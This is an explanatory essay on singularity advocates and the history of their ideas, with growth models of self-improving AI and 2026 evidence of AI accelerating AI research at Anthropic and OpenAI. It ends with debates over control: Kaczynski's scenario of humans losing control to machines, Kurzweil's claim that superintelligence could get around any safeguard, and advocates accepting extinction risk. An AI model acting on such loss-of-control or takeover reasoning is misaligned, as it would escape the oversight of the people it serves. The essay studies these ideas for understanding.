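# Singularity advocates on self-improving AI, and whether people can direct technological history

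## What do singularity advocates believe?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world so much that earlier patterns of history no longer hold. Most people who expect one think artificial intelligence will cause it. They believe computers will match the best human minds, then surpass them and take over the work of invention. The result is usually called superintelligence, an intellect much better than the best humans at almost every mental task. Some advocates expect it to end poverty, disease and even death. Some think it could kill everyone, and many think both outcomes are possible.

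The speed they expect comes from self-improving AI, meaning AI that does the research and engineering needed to make more capable AI. In an example from Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, an early guide for newcomers, programmers write a generally intelligent AI and teach it to design computer processors. It designs one that runs twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and starts on the next. Because it now thinks twice as fast, each design takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. After ten designs, just under four years have passed and the machine runs about a thousand times faster than it did at the start. In this example, the total time never reaches four years, however many doublings there are, which is why Worley could describe technology as progressing "infinitely fast".

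The example assumes that doubling the speed of a very fast chip is no harder than doubling the speed of a slow one. It also leaves out the time needed to manufacture each new chip, which does not shrink just because the designer thinks faster. Worley's answer to the manufacturing problem was nanotechnology, machinery that would build things atom by atom, but he conceded that the nanotechnology of the day ruled out a sudden takeoff (a rapid transition from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI).

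The loop can also run entirely in software, without a factory. *Lexicon of Terms*, a glossary of the futurist vocabulary of the time, defines "seed AI" as a program of limited intelligence that rewrites its own source code, with each round of improvement building on the last. The statistician I. J. Good had long before called this kind of feedback an "intelligence explosion."

### Vinge and the Extropians

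In mathematics and physics, a singularity is a place where a model stops giving usable answers. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to technological progress in a conversation later reported by his colleague Stan Ulam. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave it its present meaning. He recalled first using "technological singularity" in a panel discussion, according to a quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. He followed this with a 900-word piece in the magazine *Omni* in 1983. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the written version of a talk he gave at a NASA symposium, became the movement's founding text.

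Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might "wake up". Large networks might do so together with their users. The link between a person and a computer might grow so close that the user counts as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. All but the biological route depend on better hardware, and Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within about thirty years mainly because hardware was improving steadily.

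Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence would matter so much by comparing it with evolution. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but humans can work through "what if" questions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran those simulations at much higher speed would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of other animals. Vinge added that speed alone might not be what matters most. He doubted that a dog's mind would ever reach a human insight, however fast it ran, and he used "strong superhumanity" for minds that are better, not just faster. Worley's chip designer gains only speed, so it is only weakly superhuman by that standard.

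Vinge also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, hardware progress would level off before runaway self-improvement began, leaving people with very powerful machines.

The Extropians, a circle of futurists around the philosopher Max More, took up the idea. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, the group started a journal in 1988, an institute in 1990, an email list in 1991 and conferences in 1992. In a glossary of the group's coinages, More (2001) defined an Extropian as someone who seeks to overcome human limits, live indefinitely long and become more intelligent. The glossary also has an entry for "Extropia", the kind of community the group hoped for. One of Extropia's five values is spontaneous order, a pattern that arises from many people's actions without anyone having designed it; markets are the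 standard example. A cover story in The Observer (1995) named the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand among the group's influences. The group's culture therefore favoured unplanned order before anyone in it had a programme for building AI.

An Extropian known as Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" in 1991. Accounts of the original definition differ slightly, but both define a singularitarian by their opinions. The *Lexicon of Terms* defines one as someone who "believes the concept of a Singularity", while the version that circulated later describes someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity.

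### The Singularitarian Principles

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young AI researcher, wanted to build a movement. By his account, quoted on the Alignment Forum, he asked Plus for ownership of the word "singularitarian", and Plus agreed. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) then redefined a singularitarian as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable "and who works to that end". He had first tried to write principles that would serve as absolute tests, strict enough to apply even to an AI, but most needed so many qualifications that they stopped being interesting. He kept four as definitions and offered the rest as descriptions of what most members thought.

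The principle Yudkowsky called Singularity allows members to hold a wide range of beliefs about what will happen. A member could expect an economic boom that ends hunger, expect the whole planet to be converted into computers, or refuse to predict anything. Yudkowsky thought that people with such different expectations should still divide their efforts in roughly the same way.

Yudkowsky broke with the older definition by requiring singularitarians to act to make a singularity more likely. He gave activism rough scores of 25 percent for helping when a chance turns up, 50 percent for looking for chances, and 80 percent for making plans and creating chances. He admitted that for many members activism might consist of waiting for something to do. He went further himself. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) laid out the technologies and resources he thought the project needed and proposed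 an institution to pursue it. The Singularity Institute opened in July 2000.

Under Yudkowsky's principle of Ultratechnology, the singularity is a natural event that people cause with machines. He wrote that getting a result by pressing a button is technology, while getting it by chanting a spell is magic. Advocates could have religious motives if they kept them out of the engineering. He expected publicity to attract mystics and wanted grounds for turning them away, though critics still went on to call the singularity "the rapture of the nerds." The principle also rules out fate. Yudkowsky used "destiny" to mean something bound to happen regardless of what anyone does, and he described the singularity as something that happens because people make it happen.

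Globalism means that a singularitarian wants a singularity for everyone. Yudkowsky compared "singularitarian" with "libertarian", which describes a person who wants liberty for a whole society, not just for himself. Someone who hopes to be the first to copy her mind into a computer and then leave the rest of humanity behind is not a singularitarian, even though she is trying to bring about a singularity. The principle does not require kindness, and a singularitarian could even believe that superintelligence would exterminate humanity, as long as she expected it to exterminate her too.

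By December 2001 the word was familiar enough for More to list it among the "obvious" terms that his glossary still lacked.

### Who uses the label now

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word "singularitarian" to a far larger public in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, but he used it more loosely. In the book, a singularitarian is anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, whether or not they do anything about it. Kurzweil also defines the singularity more loosely than Vinge did, as a period of technological change so fast and deep that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was essential to the singularity, and progress without it would produce only a glut of riches that society never properly absorbed.

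steven0461, Trenor and Sotala, in *Singularitarianism*, record a still broader use, in which the word covers anybody who predicts a singularity. They also mention Yudkowsky's suggestion, possibly a joke, that the original activists rename themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

Few people call themselves singularitarians today. Kurzweil has kept the vocabulary, including in the title of his later book, *The Singularity is Nearer*. The futurist David Wood has "singularitarian" on his business card. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, he explains that he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with as much common sense and general knowledge as any human. He thinks that it could arrive within a few decades, that people would find it very hard to control, and that the result could be dreadful or wonderful. These views differ greatly from the position of 2000, since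 someone could accept them all and still wish that nobody would ever build AGI. Wood concedes that only a small minority hold the stance.

Others still expect self-improving AI but have stopped using the word "singularity". According to *The Singularity Wars*, an account of the split, a separate organisation called Singularity University bought the Singularity Institute's annual conference and the "Singularity" brand. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On his own website, Yudkowsky complains that the term has picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations" and tells readers to forget it, then describes an AI that improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. He also calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". That includes the *Principles*, which are good evidence of what the movement's founder believed in 2000 but not of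 what he believes now.

### What could people choose?

In early texts, Worley called the singularity inevitable, and Yudkowsky argued that sooner or later someone would create a superintelligence "no matter what safeguards are in place". Yet both urged their readers to get to work. This seems odd, because it is unclear what there is to work on if the event is coming anyway.

People direct technology collectively when many of them make deliberate choices through institutions. These choices can be about whether anyone develops a technology, when, in what order relative to other technologies, and in what form. The early singularity advocates gave a different answer about whether people can direct each of these.

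Singularity advocates thought people had no choice about whether a singularity would happen. Vinge believed that if a singularity can happen, it will, because competition would defeat any ban. Yudkowsky thought that over a thousand years somebody would be bound to experiment with brains or build an AI, and that no species can continue forever with human-level minds.

Yudkowsky objected to the consequences of delaying self-improving AI. He thought that delay would leave humanity facing the same options later, while people now alive died of old age. He also thought that the coercion needed for a long delay would push the research into secret projects, probably run by rogue states or terrorists. These objections do not show that delay is impossible, and the one about coercion assumes that governments could slow the research at least somewhat.

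Yudkowsky cared most about the order in which technologies arrived. He expected nanotechnology to lead to a short, planet-wide war, and he wanted superintelligence to arrive before it. "We can only choose which will come first," he wrote of superweapons and superintelligence. He planned to bring superintelligence about first by speeding up AI, because another of his principles, Nonsuppression, ruled out holding nanotechnology back.

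Vinge thought people could influence the form the singularity takes. He observed that even a huge avalanche starts with something small, and that people have the freedom to set the initial conditions. He wanted more attention given to what he called intelligence amplification, the use of computers to extend human minds, which he thought might also be easier than building a mind from nothing. His modest proposals included chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers, and decision software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it. Worley and Yudkowsky put their hopes in "Friendly AI", machines whose goals would make them safe for people.

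The four choices affect one another. Speeding up one technology changes the order in which several arrive, and people alive at the start of a two-century delay would see little difference between it and a refusal. But an argument against one choice may not apply to the others. A reader can agree with Vinge that no ban would hold and still think that people will decide what kind of superintelligence they get.

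Many people doubt that societies can make any of these choices well, or at all. In 1991 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier contrasted "stewards", who want to manage the world as a precious resource, with extropians, who would rather let something like evolution change it. The entry on stewards in the *Lexicon of Terms* adds that this description of extropians does not fit everyone who uses the name.

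The case against collective direction rests on three arguments. The first is that nobody can foresee inventions well enough to steer them, so it is better to leave them to the market, where prices, profit and loss coordinate many separate decisions without an overall plan. The second is that competition is too strong, because any company or country that holds back gives an advantage to its rivals. The third comes from technological determinists, who think that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. They argue that inventions come in a more or less fixed order, so once the earlier ones exist, somebody will make the next one, whatever anyone else decides.

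## When do they expect self-improving AI, and how fast would it improve?

How much time people have to direct self-improving AI depends on when it arrives and how quickly it then improves. People could hold elections, negotiate treaties and change their minds if the improvement took decades, but they would have to rely on safeguards its builders had already prepared if it took a weekend. Singularity advocates have defended both timescales and most of those in between.

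### Three schools of thought

By 2007 Yudkowsky was annoyed that people kept combining incompatible ideas under the word "singularity". In a post that year for the blog of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he separated three schools of thought and gave each a fairly modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

Kurzweil belongs to the accelerating-change school. Its core claim is that change speeds up because technology helps people make more technology, and that people misjudge the future because they expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lives. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive.

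Vinge's school is called the event horizon. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a world containing smarter minds will differ in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that world at all, just as nobody could know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move without playing chess as well as Deep Blue. The idea still has followers inside AI companies. In an anonymous interview for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), one company scientist defended the word "singularity" and described it as an event horizon.

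Yudkowsky placed himself and Good in the intelligence-explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until the process produces superintelligence.

Someone can hold all three core claims at once, and they support one another. The strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of computer chips doubles about every two years, as far as 2099, and suppose smarter-than-human AI arrives along the way. A strict believer in the event horizon would call the rest of the curve worthless. A strict believer in the explosion would call it far too low, because the designers would now think at the speed of transistors instead of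 neurons. Those two believers also disagree with each other, since "it will quickly redesign itself" is a prediction about what a smarter-than-human mind will do. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already disputed the claim of total unpredictability in 1998.)

Only the accelerating-change school has a method for predicting when inventions will arrive. Someone who believes in the intelligence explosion can be confident that a takeoff would be fast and still have little idea when it will start.

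### Good's argument

The explosion school takes its reasoning from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs in four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
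4. Those machines could design better ones still, so an intelligence explosion follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows almost directly from the definition. If people design the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to design something better than itself.

The fourth step requires more than the definition, which doesn't specify how much better the next machine is or how long it takes to design. Suppose the second machine is 10 percent better than the first, the third is 5 percent better than the second, and the gains keep halving. The machines then keep improving forever, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. For an explosion, the gains have to stay large and the time between them has to stay short.

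### The growth equation

A simple equation makes the missing assumption visible. Let I be the intelligence of the best AI, and suppose it grows according to

dI/dt = c × I^k

The left side is the speed at which intelligence grows. The constant c sets the basic pace, and the exponent k measures how much being smarter helps with becoming smarter. With c = 0.1 a year and I = 1 at the start, intelligence grows very differently under three values of k.

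| Year | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

In all three cases, intelligence initially grows at 10 percent a year. With k = 0.5, the rate falls to 5 percent by the time I reaches 4. With k = 1, it stays at 10 percent, which is ordinary exponential growth. With k = 1.5, it reaches 20 percent a year when I is 4 and 100 percent a year when I is 100. Mathematicians call growth with k above 1 hyperbolic, and its curve goes to infinity at year 1/(c × (k − 1)), which is year 20 for k = 1.5.

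The equation stops being useful at the point where intelligence becomes infinite, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Some physical limit would stop a real machine's intelligence from growing before then, though possibly at a level far above human intelligence.

Worley's self-improving chip designer corresponds to k = 2 and c = 0.25. With these values, the formula reaches infinity at year four, as in Worley's story.

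The dispute about takeoff speed is therefore mostly a dispute about k, which is hard to settle for two reasons. First, k may change over time, for example by staying above 1 for a few years and then dropping. Second, values just above and just below 1 produce similar growth for a long time. With k = 1.1, intelligence reaches about 9.3 after 20 years, compared with 7.4 under plain exponential growth, and does not become infinite until year 100.

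### Do the easy gains run out?

In 1998 a group of scientists, philosophers and science-fiction writers published comments on Vinge's essay. Yudkowsky expected the fastest self-improvement and thought its last stage might take less than a second. Several others in the same circle thought Vinge had badly overestimated the speed.

The economist Robin Hanson criticized the picture of a lone engineer who becomes 1 percent smarter, then uses the extra intelligence to repeat the improvement a little sooner. The engineer's intelligence would go to infinity only if each 1 percent gain stayed as easy as the last. Hanson expected the gains to get harder, because people tend to make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and later years of schooling add less to what a student can produce. Factory workers speed up with practice, but by smaller and smaller amounts.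 Average IQ scores had risen throughout the century, but no faster towards its end. Better computers had made chip engineers much more capable for decades, but Moore's law had not sped up.

Hanson also distinguished a jump in output from faster growth. When some kind of thinking suddenly gets cheaper, the economy produces more, but it may then keep growing at its old rate.

More, the philosopher at the centre of the Extropian circle, had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that much would follow quickly. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and their cognitive scientists had not yet made anyone drastically smarter. A very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. To change anything in the outside world, it would need money and the cooperation of companies and slower people. Businesses had owned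 computers for decades before they reorganised enough to become much more productive. More wrote that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and thought huge improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

The part of More's objection about institutions is stronger than the part about getting from human-level to superhuman intelligence. Companies, laws and building sites would slow the effects of superintelligence on everyone else, but they would not necessarily slow software that rewrites software. On the second part, More conceded that millions of fast minds working together would make impressively swift progress, though still without a break in history. He treated those millions as a special case, but once a program can do a scientist's work, its owner can run as many copies as the available computers will hold.

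The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a similar objection, writing that a "simple resistive term" removes any singularity. He was right about the mathematics. Subtracting a drag of 0.01 × I² from the k = 1.5 equation makes intelligence level off at 100 instead of going to infinity. But the equation doesn't determine how large the drag is in reality. If it were a hundred times weaker, intelligence would level off at a million, so far above human intelligence that people would hardly care that it was finite.

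### Thorstad's case against the explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the modern version of this case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants that AI may approach human intelligence and that "general intelligence" is a meaningful idea, which some other critics deny, but he objects to the assumptions about growth.

Even quick exponential growth is too slow for what advocates predict. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase in intelligence takes almost 350 years. If intelligence doubles every two years, it takes twenty. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days and moderate if it lasts months or years, and he thinks one or the other is very likely. Thorstad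 replies that such extraordinary claims need correspondingly strong evidence, and that showing hyperbolic growth is physically possible falls well short of that.

Accelerating growth often stops accelerating. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population, which had followed one fairly well until then. The curve went to infinity in 2026, when the actual population was a little over eight billion. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around eleven billion by 2100.

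Thorstad also has better evidence than Hanson had for the claim that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that the remaining fish get harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, and Moore's law held over that period only because the industry put much more money and labour into it.

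This evidence makes an explosion harder to achieve, but it does not by itself show that k is below 1. Chip capacity kept growing exponentially throughout the eighteenfold decline because research effort grew fast enough to make up for it. People supplied that effort, and a company can hire and train only so many of them. If AI supplies it, each improvement in AI also adds to the effort going into the next one. The outcome then depends on whether the supply of automated researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

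### What if computing power is limited?

Automated researchers need more than ideas. They have to test them, and large experiments tie up a lot of computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

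Labour here includes the work of AI as well as people. If a company gets ten times as much labour and no new computers, progress speeds up about 3.5 times. The speedup is less than tenfold because the extra researchers spend much of their time waiting for computers.

The same formula gives a rough condition for an explosion with a fixed stock of computers. Suppose AI does all the research, its labour grows in proportion to I, and each doubling of I multiplies the research input needed for a given percentage gain by 2^h. Here h measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The growth equation then has k = 1.55 − h, so self-improvement accelerates if h is below 0.55 and slows down if h is above it. When computing power can grow as fast as the AI does, the threshold rises to 1, so an explosion can happen even if ideas get harder to find much faster.

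In the formula, labour can substitute for computers indefinitely, with diminishing returns, which may overstate how much extra researchers can help. If a useful experiment needs a fixed amount of computing power and nobody can design around that, extra researchers add nothing once every machine is busy. Further progress then has to wait for factories to make more chips. Worley had to appeal to nanotechnology because of the same obstacle. But an AI researcher with good judgement might choose better experiments and need fewer of them, as experienced human researchers do.

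### The dated forecasts

Some advocates have committed themselves to dates.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not before the end of the 20th century | Did not happen |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Still open |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | Self-improving AI that reaches superhuman level | 2010, preferably 2005 | Did not happen |
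| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI, then the singularity | 2029, then 2045 | Still open |

Yudkowsky's date of 2010 was a target for a project, and he wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* that it was "not the most likely date". He chose it because he thought AI would probably have to arrive by then to beat nanotechnology and other destructive technologies, though he allowed that AI and nanotechnology might both develop more slowly. The project missed its target, and the kind of nanotechnology he feared had not arrived by 2010 either, so he was also wrong about the deadline.

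Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. He chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He reached that figure by extending exponential trends, as an accelerating-change forecaster would. Someone who believed in an intelligence explosion and accepted 2029 for human-level AI would have little reason to expect the Singularity to take another sixteen years.

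Four forecasts are too few to judge anyone's method by, and technological forecasters in general have a mixed record. The predicted dates that have passed were all too early, but those still in the future look much less eccentric than they did ten years ago.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Until recently, arguments about how fast AI would improve itself had to rely on analogies with schools, drugs and crop yields. By 2026, AI was doing enough of the research at AI companies that outsiders could try to measure the feedback loop of AI improving AI directly.

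*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The team looked at internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

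Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate of Anthropic's rate of improvement as 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR got this figure from an index that combines results on many tests into a single score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this drop could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are.

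METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up and said that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

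Two critics have proposed other causes. One of them, Tadepalli, points out that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. Once he counts that growth, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half. The split depends partly on how credit is assigned, because on his account the company bought the extra computers in response to the help from AI. The distinction still matters for the size of the loop, since a speed-up that depends on buying more computers can go only as fast as the company can get them.

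The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes begun in 2024, doubts that AI assistance was the main cause. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were not yet good enough to explain that jump. Anthropic had no such jump in 2024 but had one of similar size in late 2025, so it may have made the same advance in training later. METR's attribution to AI could still be right, but the evidence that would settle the question is largely redacted.

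Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubled pace to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right about the cause. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. If only the methods are speeding up, they have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help. Cotra estimates that labour has to rise around ten times, as if each researcher could do ten days of work in one. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, put the figure at about twelve.

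That calculation already accounts for Hanson's and Thorstad's objections. A one-time gain in researchers' speed would have given Anthropic a burst of progress that faded as the easy ideas ran out. To sustain a doubled pace, Anthropic needed the help from AI to keep growing faster than the problems got harder. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop a further speed-up. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.) Cotra thinks that if the gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

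An explosion would require the pace to keep increasing, not just double once. On the index METR used, steady exponential growth looks roughly like a straight line. A line that gets steeper once and then stays straight fits k = 1 with a larger c, whereas k above 1 would make the line keep bending upwards. The public data are sparse and noisy, but on nostalgebraist's reading, each company's line has stayed about straight since it got steeper. One year of results is too short to rule out a gentle bend.

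Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration at roughly twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that the company had already crossed it.

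OpenAI's figures show more clearly which parts of the work AI can do. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured how uneven the agents' abilities are. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that without human help, the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of the jobs that involved checking training runs, but failed at 75 percent of the complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

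This unevenness limits the overall speed-up. If AI did half of a project instantly and people did the other half at their usual pace, the project would take half as long, and making the AI faster would not help. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks. But the limit rises as agents take over more of the work. If they did 90 percent of the project instantly, it would take a tenth as long.

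### What forecasters expect now

METR's findings changed some forecasts within days. The AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, regularly updates its forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's dates only slightly earlier.

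On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They estimated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speedup less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November.

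The group checked the new date in several ways. Extending recent progress in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains that staff reported gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. These methods agree fairly well, but most rely on METR's assessment or on figures from inside Anthropic, so an error in either would shift several dates together.

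In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 AI researchers they had invited. Most expected AI to move from assisting programmers to doing research on its own, and 20 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. The sample leans towards people who take the idea seriously, because Field and colleagues found some of them by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion".

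## Who do they think should control it?

Advocates who agree about when self-improving AI will arrive can disagree about who should control it. They have proposed its programmers, governments, markets, people merged with machines, and the machines themselves. Some don't want anyone to build it. Yudkowsky first wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible and later wanted to ban it worldwide.

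### Build it as fast as possible

In 2000 Yudkowsky thought humanity's best chance of survival was to create superintelligence quickly, and he did not want any person to control the result. He had once been sure that a superintelligent mind would also be "super-ethical", and in 2001 he still thought this was probably true. He also expected its power to make human rivalries irrelevant. Because it would affect everyone alike, he thought it hardly mattered who built it.

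He had a humanitarian reason to hurry, besides the danger that nanotechnology would come first. About 150,000 people died every day, and he hoped superintelligence would end death. He accepted that it might kill everyone instead, an outcome he called a "Shiva-Singularity". He thought humanity might choose to go ahead even then, because dying while creating something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age.

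The death toll supports hurrying only if waiting would do little to reduce the risk. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people die during a year's delay, or 0.9 percent of the six billion alive in 2000. If the extra year of safety work lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.9 percentage points, it saves more of those people than die during the delay. Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting. Yudkowsky rejected waiting because he thought it would not improve the odds.

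### Four reasons not to suppress technology

Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology but refused to hold it back, and he gave four reasons for this principle of Nonsuppression.

One was that anyone trying to suppress a technology would face rivals trying to suppress a different one. Some futurists thought nanotechnology would save the world and AI would destroy it, while others thought the reverse. If each group sabotaged the other's work, both would lose, and less far-sighted people would end up in charge.

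He also worried about rogue developers, as he did when arguing against delaying AI. He compared banning nanotechnology to refusing to build nuclear weapons during the Second World War, which could have let Hitler win. But he supported stopping the spread of nuclear weapons once they existed.

His third worry was that fear would spread from one technology to others. He thought a politician who had learned to regulate nanotechnology would soon want to regulate AI and brain implants too. He compared campaigning for such laws to dropping a match in a fireworks factory.

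The last reason was human fallibility. Yudkowsky did not trust himself to know which technologies the future would need, and nanotechnology might be necessary for the computers that would run AI. He wrote that steering by suppressing technologies was like trying to steer a car "by shooting out the tires".

### Give up some research, or merge with the machines

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for suppression in a widely read essay for *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy had started to worry after meeting Kurzweil in 1998 and reading an early copy of his next book, which quoted a passage about two ways most people could lose control. They might leave so many decisions to machines that turning the machines off would amount to suicide. Or a tiny elite might keep control of the machines and no longer need anyone else's work. Joy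 found the reasoning hard to dismiss, then discovered that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people, had written it.

Joy thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were in some ways more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and large facilities, but a small group might be able to misuse the newer technologies with little more than knowledge. The products of these technologies might also copy themselves. He called for "relinquishment", or giving up some kinds of research. Under his proposal, inspectors would check that countries complied, and scientists would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath.

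Kurzweil agreed about the dangers but thought only a totalitarian government could enforce such a broad ban. He expected a ban to drive the research underground, to the least responsible people, and to deprive the sick of cures. He wanted to give up only narrowly defined dangerous technologies, such as nanomachines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, and to spend much more on defences. He pointed to computer viruses, which had done damage but had never destroyed the networks they spread through, because defenders kept up with them.

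He had no comparable rule for superintelligence. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he argued that a greater intelligence could eventually get around any technical safeguard a lesser one devised. He hoped instead that people would merge with their machines, first through devices in the brain, so that the most powerful minds would grow out of human ones. To make those minds more likely to have good values, he advised people to promote liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in their own society.

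It is unclear how much control people would keep if they merged with machines. Kurzweil forecast a billion-to-one ratio of machine to human intelligence for 2045. In a merged mind with anything like that ratio, the biological part would contribute almost nothing to decisions. Merging was supposed to avoid the problem of making sure that machines take on human values, but the person would stay in control only if the machine part had already taken on theirs.

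### Spread the power out

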